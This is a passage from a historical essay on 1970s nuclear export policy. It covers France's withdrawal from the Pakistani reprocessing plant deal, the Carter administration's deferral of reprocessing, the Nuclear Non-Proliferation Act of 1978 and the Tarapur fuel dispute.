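De Guiringaud explained the new approach to Ford and Kissinger on 1 October 1976. In remarks that Sarkar quotes, he said France wanted to be seen as acting on its own, although it was coordinating with Washington. He asked for advance notice of any American statement so that Paris could publish its own first.

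The United States was offering France favours during the same period. A 1964 directive barred American help for French nuclear weapons, but in May 1976 Kissinger advised Ford to make an exception by letting Control Data sell France an advanced computer for its weapons programme. He wrote that this could help win French cooperation on "sensitive nuclear transfers such as national reprocessing facilities". American officials had also decided to ease the rules on French reactor sales to the Soviet Union and to simplify the approvals that the reactor builder Framatome needed because it used licensed American technology.

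Sarkar regards these concessions as bargains, and Kissinger's memorandum shows that he intended the computer as one. It is harder to show that they changed French policy on Pakistan. France signed the agreements for the plant after receiving several of the concessions, and changed its policy only after Chirac left office. The concessions probably made it easier for Giscard to do what he already wanted.

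### A renunciation that spared Pakistan

In December 1976, after the third meeting of the new council, France announced that it would authorise no more sales of reprocessing plants. (Sarkar's article misdates the announcement to December 1974.) *French nuclear decision*, a press report in Papers Past, said the decision would apparently not affect the contract with Pakistan. France thus renounced future sales but kept the one disputed order it still had.

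Within weeks, however, France was willing to cancel that order too, according to a British file from early 1977 described in Nonproarchive's *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023). The file also records that Pakistan was unlikely to agree before its election on 7 March. At this stage France still wanted Pakistan's consent and left the Americans to obtain it.

On 17 January 1977, three days before he left office, Kissinger wrote to de Guiringaud that he had consulted the incoming Carter administration and asked Bhutto to postpone the plant indefinitely. According to the State Department's *Telegram 10323 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*, the Americans preferred that Pakistan buy reactors, fuel and perhaps a fuel fabrication plant from France instead. French industry might then have gained more business than it lost.

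Bhutto could not easily signal any change on the contract during an election campaign. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* attributes this difficulty to "nationalistic sensitivities". Meanwhile, work continued at Chashma. Canada had already cut off nuclear exports and technical aid to Pakistan. Britain supported the effort to stop the plant but left the public argument to the United States and Canada.

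In April, Warren Christopher, the acting secretary of state, proposed a more generous package to President Carter. Pakistan could buy advanced weapons such as F-5E fighters for cash. It would also receive economic aid, a guaranteed supply of reactor fuel, and American financing for a French reactor. Christopher thought the package had a good chance of persuading Bhutto, but Carter was sceptical. In the margins, he objected to the amount of aid, wanted to limit the aircraft on offer, and questioned why the United States should finance a French sale.

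Bhutto might have refused to cancel the purchase anyway, since he had once said that Pakistanis would "eat grass" to get nuclear weapons. On 5 July 1977, after a dispute over the election results, the army overthrew him and General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq took power. The decision to cancel now fell to Zia, who had his own reasons to keep the plant.

French technology had begun to reach Pakistan, mostly as blueprints, according to press reports in June. The Glenn amendment of August 1977 required the United States to end most aid to a country that acquired reprocessing technology. The administration stopped development aid to Pakistan in September without a formal announcement.

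By October the French were working out how to leave the contract. Arthur Hummel, the American ambassador in Islamabad, thought that the United States had "virtually achieved our objective" and could resume aid. Arthur Hartman, the ambassador in Paris, disagreed. He wanted proper assurances that the contract was dead, and he warned that renewed aid might weaken the French position while they were trying to end it. Senior officials agreed with Hartman.

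The National Security Archive dates France's decision against the sale to early 1978. Hummel's report suggests that France had decided in the autumn of 1977 that it wanted to withdraw but had not yet decided how.

### Coprocessing

France then offered to keep building the plant, but with a design that would produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium instead of pure plutonium. This process is called coprocessing.

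In ordinary reprocessing by solvent extraction, operators dissolve the spent fuel in nitric acid and mix the solution with an organic solvent. The solvent takes up the uranium and plutonium together and leaves most of the radioactive waste in the acid. To get pure plutonium, operators then change it chemically so that it moves into fresh acid while the uranium stays in the solvent.

A coprocessing plant is designed to separate plutonium from uranium only partially, so some uranium always stays with the plutonium. The mixture can go into reactor fuel, but it is too dilute for a practical bomb. If it were one-tenth plutonium, for example, a bomb-maker would need 80 kg of it to get 8 kg of plutonium, the IAEA's significant quantity.

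However, a government that owned the mixture could separate the plutonium using the same chemistry as the step that the plant leaves out. This would be much easier than reprocessing spent fuel because the intensely radioactive waste would already be gone. The IAEA's safeguards glossary puts fresh mixtures of uranium and plutonium in the same class as pure plutonium compounds, one to three weeks away from finished weapon parts. Coprocessing would still have made theft harder and forced Pakistan to take an extra step that inspectors might notice.

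Zia rejected the proposal that the plant produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium instead of pure plutonium. According to an account that the National Security Archive cites, the French then became "convinced Pakistan wanted the atomic bomb" and decided to abandon the contract permanently. The refusal did not prove this, since Pakistan had already signed for an ordinary plant and accepted inspection, and any government might have resented new terms after so much foreign pressure. But the mixture would have worked just as well as reactor fuel, so Pakistan's energy needs did not easily explain the refusal.

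### A cancellation without an announcement

At the end of May 1978 the Carter administration learned that Giscard had decided against the sale. The French informed Zia and a few other governments but had not yet told China, which saw the plant as a way to strengthen Pakistan. They were annoyed when Hummel mentioned the decision to the Chinese ambassador in Islamabad, because they feared the leak would make it look as if they had given in to American pressure.

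In early August, after reports from Islamabad that France had tried to change the contract, the French foreign ministry gave a partial explanation. It argued that since Pakistan said it did not want nuclear weapons, the plant should be technically compatible with that aim. On 9 August Giscard wrote to Zia suggesting that they study ways to bring the contract into line with French non-proliferation policy. That month the French ambassador in Islamabad read Hummel a letter from Giscard, which Hummel found full of "pious sentiments". In it Giscard held out the possibility of reconsidering the matter after an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, but the Pakistanis understood that the deal was off.

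Pakistan itself made the news public on 23 August. The United States still wanted confirmation from France, because Congress would ask for it before allowing aid to resume. *Next Steps on Pakistan Reprocessing Deal* (1978), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, shows that the State Department hoped for an assurance that the deal was definitely over and that France had transferred no equipment, material or technology since the Glenn amendment became law on 4 August 1977.

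In September 1978, Carter's ambassador for non-proliferation, Gerard Smith, asked the French official André Jacomet for an official assurance that the contract had ended, and promised to keep it confidential. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978) records that Jacomet said the contract was terminated and that France would not go back on its decision, but he would not give the official assurance. He thought Chirac and the Gaullists were likely to make an issue of the cancellation if it became public, and he expected anything France told Congress to appear in the American press. He suggested that the Americans quote Zia and other Pakistani officials instead.

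Zia also wanted a French statement, and in early September he told Hummel that Paris should announce publicly that it had cancelled the project. Jacomet gave the Americans a domestic political reason for refusing. The French may also have had a financial reason, since formally admitting that they had broken the contract could have strengthened a Pakistani claim for compensation.

Washington mostly went along with the silence. The State Department had told Jacomet it would handle the matter in "as low-key a manner as possible". According to a later DefenceTalk news report, Christopher urged a low profile in a secret memorandum, warning that publicity would "severely embarrass" Giscard. On 2 October, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Pakistan that the United States could resume aid. Officials were ready to approve agreements worth $37 million and to commit a further $40 million in food aid.

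France also tried to limit the commercial damage. Jacomet hoped selling Mirage fighters to Pakistan would answer the Gaullist complaint that France was losing business, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. Pakistan may have hoped to use a contract for French trucks to revive the plant, but French diplomats told it no such deal was possible.

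Zia soon accepted the position. In November Pakistan's foreign minister, Agha Shahi, brought Giscard a letter expressing the "firm hope" that the decision would not hinder cooperation in other fields, and they discussed Mirages and missiles. Shahi also asked for talks on international storage of plutonium. Smith pointed out that this made little sense if Pakistan was not going to produce any. Jacomet agreed, but said he had accepted the idea only to keep talking to Pakistan.

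Two French technicians were still at Chashma that autumn. Jacomet said they were helping with the shell of the building and had no part in the sensitive work. He wanted to bring them home later to avoid attention. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Pakistan Reprocessing Plant* (1978), one of them was useful to the French government because he kept it informed about the site.

### What France continued to sell

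France had given up selling reprocessing plants, but it remained an ambitious nuclear exporter. Sarkar reports that the French share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 per cent in 1965–1969 to 18 per cent in 1975–1979. The main business was large reactors, and the council's policy of December 1976 supported their sale. France promised to guarantee fuel for every country that bought a French reactor, so that customers would not need their own enrichment or reprocessing plants.

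Foreign utilities could also send their spent fuel to France for reprocessing at La Hague in Normandy. This gave France the work and kept the technology at home. It also gave the French government some control over when and in what form customers got their plutonium back, which it would have lost by selling them a plant. Reprocessing fuel for customers was therefore safer than exporting plants, although it did not determine what customers might do with the plutonium once they had it back.

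The policy also suited France's own energy plans. Hilfrich records that at the London economic summit in May 1977, Giscard insisted that any discussion of reprocessing should begin with "energy needs, not the Non-Proliferation Treaty". He opposed the spread of reprocessing plants to countries such as Pakistan, but he did not share Carter's wish to limit the use of plutonium as fuel. In *Giscard's Legacy*, Lellouche (1983) lists commercial reprocessing among the fields in which France made impressive advances under Giscard, and notes that France did far better than other Western industrial nations during the nuclear recession of those years. It is unclear how much of this success came from the change in export policy, because France was also building many reactors for itself.

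Some of France's continuing exports also carried proliferation risks. A French-led consortium won the order for South Africa's first two power reactors in 1976, although South Africa had not joined the NPT and was running an enrichment plant without inspection. France also sold Iraq a research reactor, Osirak, that used highly enriched uranium. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted safeguards, but Israel considered the reactor dangerous and bombed it in 1981. In 1978 France was also proposing to sell a reactor to China.

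France became stricter with India after the 1974 test. The foreign ministry began renegotiating French nuclear contracts there, according to the Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*. The CEA, however, had sent its Indian counterpart a telegram congratulating it on the explosion.

### The unfinished plant and the centrifuges

Pakistan kept pursuing the Chashma plant after France withdrew. In September 1978 a member of Giscard's staff told the American embassy that Pakistan was determined to finish the plant alone and had made inquiries in Rome, Tokyo and Madrid. Washington had also heard that a French firm, Robatel, had a licence to export centrifuges for the plant. The centrifuges would have been for reprocessing, not for enriching uranium. Jacomet "flatly denied" that France had issued any licence.

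The Americans wanted Pakistan to promise not to build a reprocessing plant of its own. In August, Yaqub Khan objected that this was a new condition that Pakistan "not sin in the future". He added that if his government really wanted such a plant, it would not matter how many assurances it had given. Shahi told the Americans that Pakistan had an "unfettered right to do what it wishes".

On 4 November 1978 the United States asked twelve governments in the suppliers' group to keep sensitive technology from Pakistan. Most agreed that the problem was serious. Jacomet expected the most trouble from Italy and West Germany, and complained that the West Germans "don't care at all about France's nonproliferation policy". A West German diplomat doubted that Pakistan wanted to finish the plant and said his country's export controls were more than adequate, but Pakistan had already bought important equipment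 in West Germany.

The plant made little progress without French help. It is still uncertain how much technology SGN had transferred, but the Wilson Center quotes one assessment that the French left an "empty shell" and that it stayed that way for decades. Jacomet told the Americans in November 1978 that Pakistan might never be able to develop the sensitive parts alone. The cancellation worked to the extent that Pakistan lost its quickest route to a large stock of plutonium.

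Pakistan had already started on another route to a bomb, uranium enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands, had stolen Urenco's designs for gas centrifuges. He then built a network to buy the parts, many of which, such as inverters, were not on the suppliers' trigger list. Suspicious purchases revealed the programme in 1978, but Britain banned inverter exports too late to stop a shipment, and Pakistan soon learned to copy the equipment.

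American intelligence had been looking mainly for plutonium. In 1974 analysts thought it "highly unlikely" that a country could build a centrifuge plant without their noticing, and some doubted that Pakistan was capable of it. As late as April 1978 the CIA wrote that losing the French plant would sharply reduce the chance of a Pakistani explosive programme, and that even a crude device was "probably many years away". By January 1979 analysts had concluded that Pakistan had probably obtained all the technology critical to running an enrichment plant. They expected it to be able to test a device using highly enriched uranium by 1983, or more likely 1984.

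Pakistan was pursuing both enrichment and reprocessing while the French contract was still in force. The Dutch suspected Khan of spying in 1975, and the Americans later found intelligence from 1977 about Pakistani attempts to import critical components for enrichment. The French cancellation therefore did not start the centrifuge programme, though it may have made the programme more important to Pakistan.

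Over the next three years the United States made about 300 further requests to other governments to block exports to Pakistan. The American arms control agency claimed that the tighter controls delayed enrichment by two years, though it was judging a policy it had supported. Washington cut off aid again in April 1979 because of the enrichment plant. It eased its pressure after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, because it then needed Pakistan's help. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

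### Who paid for the cancellation

The dispute over the broken contract continued into the early 1990s, when Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif settled it with France during a visit to Paris. Nonproarchive's *Pages 238-240 from FCO 177-540*, a summary of a British file, gives the sum as 650 million francs. It says that France agreed to compensate Pakistan for its investment in infrastructure, but also that the French "accepted" this amount, which could mean that Pakistan paid France. A second Nonproarchive summary, *Pages 256-257 from FCO 177-540*, confirms that France provided the compensation.

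Pakistan received the settlement as credits for buying French goods, so much of the benefit went to French exporters. During the same visit, France agreed to sell Pakistan three minesweepers for 1,300 million francs, twice the amount of the settlement. France had also agreed to supply hydroelectric and oil-fired power stations. The British regarded the settlement and the power stations as the price France had paid to get out of the reprocessing deal.

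Pakistan also hoped for a nuclear reactor. In 1990 President François Mitterrand made a political commitment to supply one, but the two countries never turned it into a formal agreement. French officials told the British that France would not discuss the reactor further unless Pakistan joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards, a condition that France had refused to impose on any country when it sold the plant at Chashma.

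## Carter's policy and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978

While American officials were urging other countries to do without reprocessing plants, a group of American companies was building a large one at Barnwell, South Carolina. Foreign customers could fairly ask why the technology was too dangerous for them but not for Americans. Presidents Ford and Carter responded by putting off commercial reprocessing at home. Congress went further in 1978 by changing the terms on which American firms could export reactors and fuel.

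### Ford's deferral and Carter's

Ford ordered a review of nuclear policy in the summer of 1976, when Carter was already campaigning on the issue. Martinez (2002), in *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981*, argues that opposing reprocessing let Carter appeal to environmentalists while assuring the industry that he accepted nuclear power. In a history published by PBS, the engineer A. David Rossin, a critic of the policy, recalls that Carter promised in San Diego on 25 September to stop the Barnwell reprocessing plant until it was safe and the country needed it, and then to let it run only on a multinational basis.

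Ford's advisers did not expect a delay in reprocessing to do much harm. In a memorandum in the collection of the State Department's Office of the Historian, they told him that reprocessing was "useful but not crucial" to nuclear power for at least the next 10 to 20 years. They also warned that opponents of nuclear power were exploiting doubts about reprocessing and waste, and that six more states would vote on anti-nuclear initiatives in November.

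Ford announced his decision on 28 October, five days before the election. *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (Ford, 1976) declared that avoiding proliferation "must take precedence over economic interests". The United States would no longer regard reprocessing as "a necessary and inevitable step" in the fuel cycle, and would delay its commercial use until the world could control the risks. Ford called on all countries not to export enrichment or reprocessing technology for at least three years. Customers that accepted limits on their own programmes would get help with their spent fuel and binding letters of intent for fuel supply.

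Carter also admitted two weaknesses in the American position. The United States now supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports, so it could not control the trade alone. Its enrichment plants were still fully booked, so it could not sign new fuel orders until Congress approved more capacity.

Carter won the election and took a harder line. In his *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* of 7 April 1977 (Carter, 1977), he deferred commercial reprocessing "indefinitely" and said that Barnwell would receive "neither Federal encouragement nor funding". He promised more enrichment capacity and legislation to guarantee fuel deliveries to foreign customers. The United States would "continue to embargo" exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, so American firms lost no export business in these plants beyond what they had already lost under Ford.

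The announcement did not bar Barnwell's owners from finishing the plant with their own money. But in December 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses civil reactors and nuclear exports, ended its proceedings on the general use of plutonium fuel, which left the plant without a domestic market. Barnwell never reprocessed any commercial fuel. According to GAO's *Evaluation of Federal support of the Barnwell reprocessing plant*, the Department of Energy announced that the government would eventually take over the spent fuel that utilities had expected to send for reprocessing.

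Carter also postponed the commercial use of breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume and depend on reprocessing to recover it. He tried to cancel the main American project, a demonstration breeder on the Clinch River in Tennessee, but Congress kept funding it throughout his presidency. Because this public project had allies in Congress, it was harder for him to hold back than a private plant that needed federal support.

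### The argument from example

Ford had said that domestic programmes must be "compatible with our international position on reprocessing". According to the abstract of *The 1977 US policy to defer reprocessing*, Carter went further and meant the deferral to set an example that would turn other countries away from such technology.

The argument against reprocessing in the United States rested partly on fairness and partly on economics. South Korea had complained that the Americans tolerated reprocessing in Japan, and a working plant in South Carolina would have made that complaint much stronger. Buyers also said they needed reprocessing plants to save uranium. If the country with the most reactors could do without one, a country with one or two reactors would have trouble claiming a civil need, and its insistence on a plant would look more like an interest in weapons.

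Such an example persuades only countries in similar circumstances. Carter acknowledged that the United States had coal, while many countries saw nuclear power as their only way to depend less on foreign oil. For France, West Germany and Japan, plutonium was also a way to depend less on foreign uranium. The United States was keeping its enrichment plants and planned to expand them, so a sceptical customer could see the deferral as advice to keep buying American fuel.

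Carter weakened the example on the day he announced the policy. He told reporters that he did not want to stop countries such as France and West Germany from using the reprocessing plants they already had, according to Papers Past's *America moves to limit nuclear fuel*. He would only urge them not to sell such plants. This avoided a quarrel with the allies, but it restored the distinction between countries that could be trusted with reprocessing and those that could not. The distinction was hard to apply even among allies. Michael Armacost, who handled East Asia on Carter's National Security Council staff, wrote that after the United States had tacitly accepted West Germany's sale to Brazil, forcing Japan to refrain from reprocessing "would smack of gross discrimination against a close ally".

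Carter also had no good solution for utilities that were running out of room for spent fuel. This shortage gave them a reason to reprocess the fuel regardless of the price of uranium. At the London economic summit in May 1977, he rejected storing other countries' spent fuel in the United States as impractical. Hilfrich reports that Chancellor Schmidt then told the Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, that the Americans could not offer a complete fuel service after all. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, realised after the summit that accepting spent fuel was "a key incentive" if others were to give up reprocessing.

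### What the act required

Carter sent Congress a non-proliferation bill three weeks after his April statement. The *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* (NNPA) became law on 10 March 1978. It covered exports of reactors, nuclear material and sensitive technology for peaceful uses.

Buyers had to accept IAEA safeguards on what they imported, protect it against theft, and use none of it for nuclear explosives or research on them. They needed American consent before passing it to another country or reprocessing American-supplied fuel. New cooperation agreements also had to give the United States a veto over reprocessing any fuel that had been in an American-supplied reactor, even if the fuel came from elsewhere.

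The act also set a test for consent. For a plant that had not reprocessed power-reactor fuel before March 1978, the secretaries of energy and state had to judge that its use would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They had to give most weight to whether the United States would have "timely warning" of a diversion, well before the diverting country could turn the material into a bomb. Few new national plants could easily pass, since a state can turn separated plutonium into weapon parts within weeks. For plants already operating, officials had only to "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions. The law thus set a looser standard for the established French and British plants than for new ones. Congress added that it did not intend to prohibit foreign reprocessing permanently or unconditionally.

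The act's most important new condition required non-nuclear-weapon states to accept full-scope safeguards or lose American supplies. To give customers time to adjust, Congress applied the condition only to licence applications filed more than eighteen months after enactment, and to earlier applications if the first shipment would take place at least twenty-four months after enactment.

Nuclear exports would stop altogether to a non-nuclear-weapon state that, after the act took effect:

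- exploded a nuclear device;
- ended IAEA safeguards or seriously violated them;
- worked with nuclear material in ways directly useful for making explosives, and did not make enough progress towards stopping.

Other suppliers would also lose American exports if they helped a non-nuclear-weapon state with such work and did not move towards ending that help, or if they agreed to put a reprocessing plant under such a state's sovereign control. The reprocessing rule applied only to agreements made after the act became law, so it did not affect West Germany's contract with Brazil or France's with Pakistan. Because both suppliers had already renounced further sales, the threat did more to discourage them from changing their minds than to stop any sale in progress.

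The act also required the United States to renegotiate its existing agreements, some of which gave it no say over reprocessing or transfers to third countries. Partners under those agreements had thirty days to agree to talks, after which they could keep receiving supplies for another twenty-three months. The President could then extend the exemption year by year, but only for a "group of nations", which in practice meant Euratom, the nuclear organisation of the European Community. Renegotiation took several years of "painstaking country-by-country" work, according to the reference entry *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)*.

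For each export licence application, the State Department first gave the administration's judgement on whether the export would harm American security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then decided whether the application met the legal conditions. If the commissioners could not find that it did, they had to publish their reasons and send the case to the President. He could still approve the export if refusing it would be "seriously prejudicial" to non-proliferation aims or would otherwise endanger national security. Congress then had sixty days in session to block the export by a vote of both houses.

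Congress paired these conditions with an offer of fuel. It told the President to seek an international fuel authority and to propose an interim stockpile large enough to run a hundred 1,000-megawatt reactors for a year. To qualify, a country without nuclear weapons would have to accept full-scope safeguards and build no new enrichment or reprocessing plants of its own. Governments never set up the authority, so customers faced the new conditions without the promised international guarantee.

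### Fuel for Tarapur

The dispute over India's Tarapur power station, near Bombay, shows how the procedure worked when a customer refused the main condition. General Electric had built the station's two reactors. The United States had agreed to supply all their fuel, and India to use no other, according to Carter's 1978 message, *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India* (The American Presidency Project). Tarapur was under IAEA safeguards, but India refused to open its other plants to inspection, including the reactor and the separation plant behind its 1974 nuclear test.

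The first case under the new law was an application that India's agent had made early in 1977 for 7,638 kg of low-enriched uranium. The NRC referred it to Carter, who approved it by executive order in April 1978. The House voted 227 to 181 against a resolution to block the shipment, as the League of Conservation Voters' *Uranium Export to India* (1978) records.

The full-scope safeguards condition was not yet in force, and the administration presented the shipment as a chance to negotiate before it took effect. Joseph Nye of the State Department told two congressional committees that a recipient had two years to put all its peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards, and that American supply after that would depend on its doing so.

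India applied for more fuel in September 1978 and August 1979. The first application was for 19,858.8 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 2.7 per cent, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980), and the second for about the same amount. Critics worried more about the plutonium the uranium would produce than about the uranium itself. They also worried about whether the United States would enforce its new law the first time a customer refused to comply.

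India had filed both applications before the eighteen-month limit expired in September 1979. But the American government held them up while it tried to persuade India to accept broader safeguards, and by the spring of 1980 the twenty-four-month limit had passed too. The administration now argued that the full-scope condition did not apply to these shipments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission pointed out in a paper that this seemed to contradict earlier official statements, and quoted Nye's testimony. India's position had some merit, since a quicker decision on the earlier application would have avoided the problem. Even so, the commissioners voted 5–0 against the exports because the grace period had expired, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Proliferation* (1980).

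The administration had already disclosed in early May that it planned to supply the fuel. *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1980) reported a State Department official as saying that a major reason was that the US wanted closer ties with India because of the conflicts in Afghanistan and Iran. On 19 June, Carter sent Congress an executive order authorising both shipments, totalling 39,718 kg, and replacement parts for the station (Carter, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, 1980).

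There was also a non-proliferation argument for the sale. If the United States stopped supplying Tarapur, India could claim that its own promises had lapsed, including the safeguards on the reactors and the limits on reprocessing their spent fuel. Withholding fuel over India's uninspected plants would therefore have put at risk the controls at Tarapur. Opponents answered that the waiver would make the law meaningless. Representative Jonathan Bingham, who sponsored the House resolution against the export, said Carter was violating the act's clear intent. If India could keep its uninspected plants and still get fuel, other customers had less reason to accept full-scope safeguards.

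Some of the campaign against the sale relied on a mistake. The League of Conservation Voters' *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980) claimed that India had used earlier fuel shipments for its nuclear explosion, but the plutonium had come from the Cirus reactor, not from Tarapur.

The House voted 299 to 98 to block the export. On 24 September the Senate defeated the same resolution by 48 votes to 46, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 96th Congress > Senate > Vote 948*, so the export could go ahead. More than twenty senators had been wavering, and Carter, who supported the export, had telephoned several of them from Air Force One, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

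The White House said the vote would support its talks with India about placing all Indian nuclear facilities under safeguards, but India never agreed to this. In 1982 the two governments arranged for France to take over as Tarapur's fuel supplier, still without full-scope safeguards. This freed the United States from a commitment that conflicted with its own law, and India kept its fuel supply and its uninspected plants. The act did little to change India's behaviour because another supplier was willing to sell on the old terms, with Washington's agreement.

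### Enriched uranium and the European allies

The United States had more influence over its European allies through reactor fuel than through reactor sales, because American plants still supplied much of the enriched uranium used in European power stations. In its 1976 platform, the Democratic Party promised to supply fuel only to countries that cooperated with strict non-proliferation measures. That September, Kissinger warned Ford that if the other suppliers would not follow voluntarily, the United States would have to "coerce them or jeopardize our non-proliferation policy". He advised against any strategy that would force such a choice.

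Early in 1977 the Carter administration held back uranium deliveries to Europe. In April Richard Cooper, an under secretary of state, told the European Commission that the embargo would end within six weeks. Hilfrich treats this promise as one of several conciliatory gestures that followed the quarrel over Brazil, but gives no figures for the delayed uranium, so it is hard to tell how far the embargo was a deliberate threat and how far a by-product of the policy review. European governments had reason to worry either way, because Washington had already disrupted their fuel contracts in 1974.

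The NNPA explicitly required partners to renegotiate existing agreements or risk losing their supplies. Schmidt called it an "unfriendly act" and a "breach of law". His complaint was reasonable, because European utilities had built reactors on the understanding that fuel would come on agreed terms, which Congress had now changed. Ford had warned in October 1976 against imposing "arbitrary new controls" on customers long after they had signed. Supporters of the act could answer that the old agreements predated India's test and that Congress had allowed two years for talks.

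Carter applied the law leniently to allies. His adviser Stuart Eizenstat had recommended as early as April 1977 that he keep some flexibility over both new and existing agreements. When Euratom's two-year exemption ran out in March 1980, Carter extended it, and later presidents renewed it every year until the old agreement expired at the end of 1995. In September 1977, before the act became law, the administration had similarly agreed to let Japan reprocess a limited amount of American-supplied fuel at a new plant at Tokai. Countries with less influence in Washington did not always get such treatment. For example, the full-scope condition held up replacement fuel for Brazil's first power reactor.

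Withholding fuel was in any case becoming less effective as a form of pressure. It could work only while European customers had no other supplier, and every interruption gave them another reason to build alternatives and to buy from Urenco or from Eurodif, the French-led enrichment consortium whose plant started up in 1979.

### The fuel cycle evaluation and Reagan's reversal

Carter had proposed the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which was Nye's idea, partly to find ways of using nuclear power without separating plutonium. It began in October 1977, and the NNPA directed the President to invite both suppliers and customers to take part. The Americans could use it to argue against plutonium on technical grounds, while the Europeans and Japanese could defend their programmes without having to stop them first.

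The participants finished in February 1980 and did not endorse the American case. They concluded that technical measures could do only a limited amount to stop a government from building nuclear weapons, which was mainly a political decision, and that no single fuel cycle was best for every country. They looked to better safeguards and international arrangements to reduce the risks. Governments that wanted to reprocess could therefore say that they had studied the alternatives and found no compelling reason to stop.

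Ronald Reagan, who took office in January 1981, abandoned the policy of example. In July he said that the United States would not obstruct reprocessing and breeder development in countries with advanced nuclear programmes where it saw no proliferation risk. In October he lifted the deferral of commercial reprocessing at home. He also supported the Clinch River breeder, but Congress stopped funding it in 1983. Clements (2024), in *Tribute to Jimmy Carter*, writes that an American prohibition on reprocessing "has held" despite Reagan's decision. Clements directs a group that campaigns against plutonium use. The word "prohibition" is misleading, because companies were legally free to seek a licence after 1981. None built a commercial plant. Uranium was cheap and few new reactors were on order, so companies had little reason to invest, which suggests that Carter had deferred an industry with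 poor prospects.

### How far other suppliers followed

Carter deferred reprocessing at home without waiting for any other government to do the same. The deferral had a real cost for Barnwell's owners, but Ford's advisers had told him that the country could manage without reprocessing for a decade or more. The sacrifice was smaller than the one Carter was asking of West Germany, whose nuclear industry depended on exports.

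No other major nuclear power gave up reprocessing at home because of the American example. France expanded its plant at La Hague, and in 1978 the British Parliament approved a new one at Windscale that would take foreign fuel as well as British. The American approach also helped France commercially. Hilfrich finds that French officials realised the policy would not affect existing plants, and that they could earn more by reprocessing other countries' fuel than by selling them plants.

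The allies did move toward the American position on exports. France renounced reprocessing sales before Carter took office, so it could not have been responding to his deferral, although its decision came less than two months after Ford called for a three-year halt. West Germany renounced such sales ten weeks after Carter's statement. The American example may have made it harder for Bonn to dismiss American pressure as commercial rivalry, but Schmidt continued to suspect commercial motives. Among the leading Western reactor exporters, only the United States and Canada required full-scope safeguards.

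### What still binds American exporters

Reagan's reversal left the NNPA's main export rules in place. The conditions on safeguards, explosive use, physical security, retransfer and reprocessing remain in the U.S. Code's *Criteria governing United States nuclear exports* (2023), and the full-scope condition is still in a separate section of the Code. Before the United States could resume nuclear trade with India, Congress had to pass a law in 2006 allowing the President to exempt that country.

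South Korea still needs American consent to reprocess fuel from American-supplied reactors, under the two countries' cooperation agreement. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States said that it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to that agreement and to American law.

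## How much trade was given up and what it achieved

The suppliers gave up only a small part of their nuclear trade in the 1970s. France lost the sale of two reprocessing plants. West Germany kept its contract with Brazil but dropped reprocessing from its plans for Iran. American industry's main example of a sale lost to the 1978 law was worth $60 million. Falling demand for reactors cost all of them much more. The restraint may have delayed Pakistan's bomb by a few years, but there is little statistical evidence on whether refusing exports slows weapons programmes in general.

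### The losses side by side

The table below converts West German marks at 2.5 to the dollar. This rate is implied by GAO's 1977 overview of foreign suppliers, which equates DM 8 billion with about $3.2 billion. At that rate, the DM 12 billion usually quoted for the Brazilian agreement is $4.8 billion. GAO gave a figure of $4 billion, while a State Department summary in the same document gave DM 15–20 billion, or $6–8 billion.

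Dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation, so figures from 1979 look somewhat too large compared with those from 1975. The French settlement with Pakistan is left in francs because it dates from the early 1990s, when the 1977 exchange rate no longer applied.

| Case | On offer | Value | Dropped | Still sold | Who bore the loss | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | French pilot reprocessing plant | Price unclear; the seller had spent $4 million by July 1975 | The plant | Two French reactors, ordered in 1980 | Saint-Gobain or South Korea | Buyer withdrawal |
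| Brazil | Up to eight West German reactors, with enrichment and reprocessing | $4–8 billion | Nothing in the signed agreement | Two reactors and the sensitive technology | Kraftwerk Union, when Brazil did not build the rest | None for the agreement; conditioning for the Urenco fuel |
| Iran | West German reactors and reprocessing technology | Unclear for reprocessing | Reprocessing technology | Reactors, until the revolution | West German industry | Renunciation |
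| Pakistan | French reprocessing plant | Price unclear; settlement of 650 million francs | The plant | Minesweepers and conventional power stations, much later | The French state, though French exporters benefited from the credits | Cancellation |
| American law of 1978 | Reactors, components and fuel | $60 million for one Argentine contract | Sales to buyers who refused full-scope safeguards | Four reactors for South Korea | American manufacturers | Conditioning |

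### Reprocessing plants compared with reactors

A power reactor was worth far more than a pilot reprocessing plant. Seven of West Germany's reactor exports were worth about $3.2 billion at their original prices, or roughly $460 million each. Saint-Gobain's work for South Korea was worth $4 million, less than one per cent of the average price of those reactors. Even if the whole plant had cost ten times that amount, it would have cost less than a tenth as much as one reactor.

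France later won a much larger order from the same customer, South Korea, which contracted in November 1980 to buy two French power reactors. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) describes the purchase as basically fulfilling commitments from the mid-1970s, when Washington opposed the reprocessing plant but not French reactor sales.

The comparison is less certain for Pakistan because the price of the plant is unclear. But French industry was not relying on sales of such plants. By 1977 it had sold three reactors to Belgium and two to South Africa, held a letter of intent from Iran for two more, and hoped to export two to four reactors a year.

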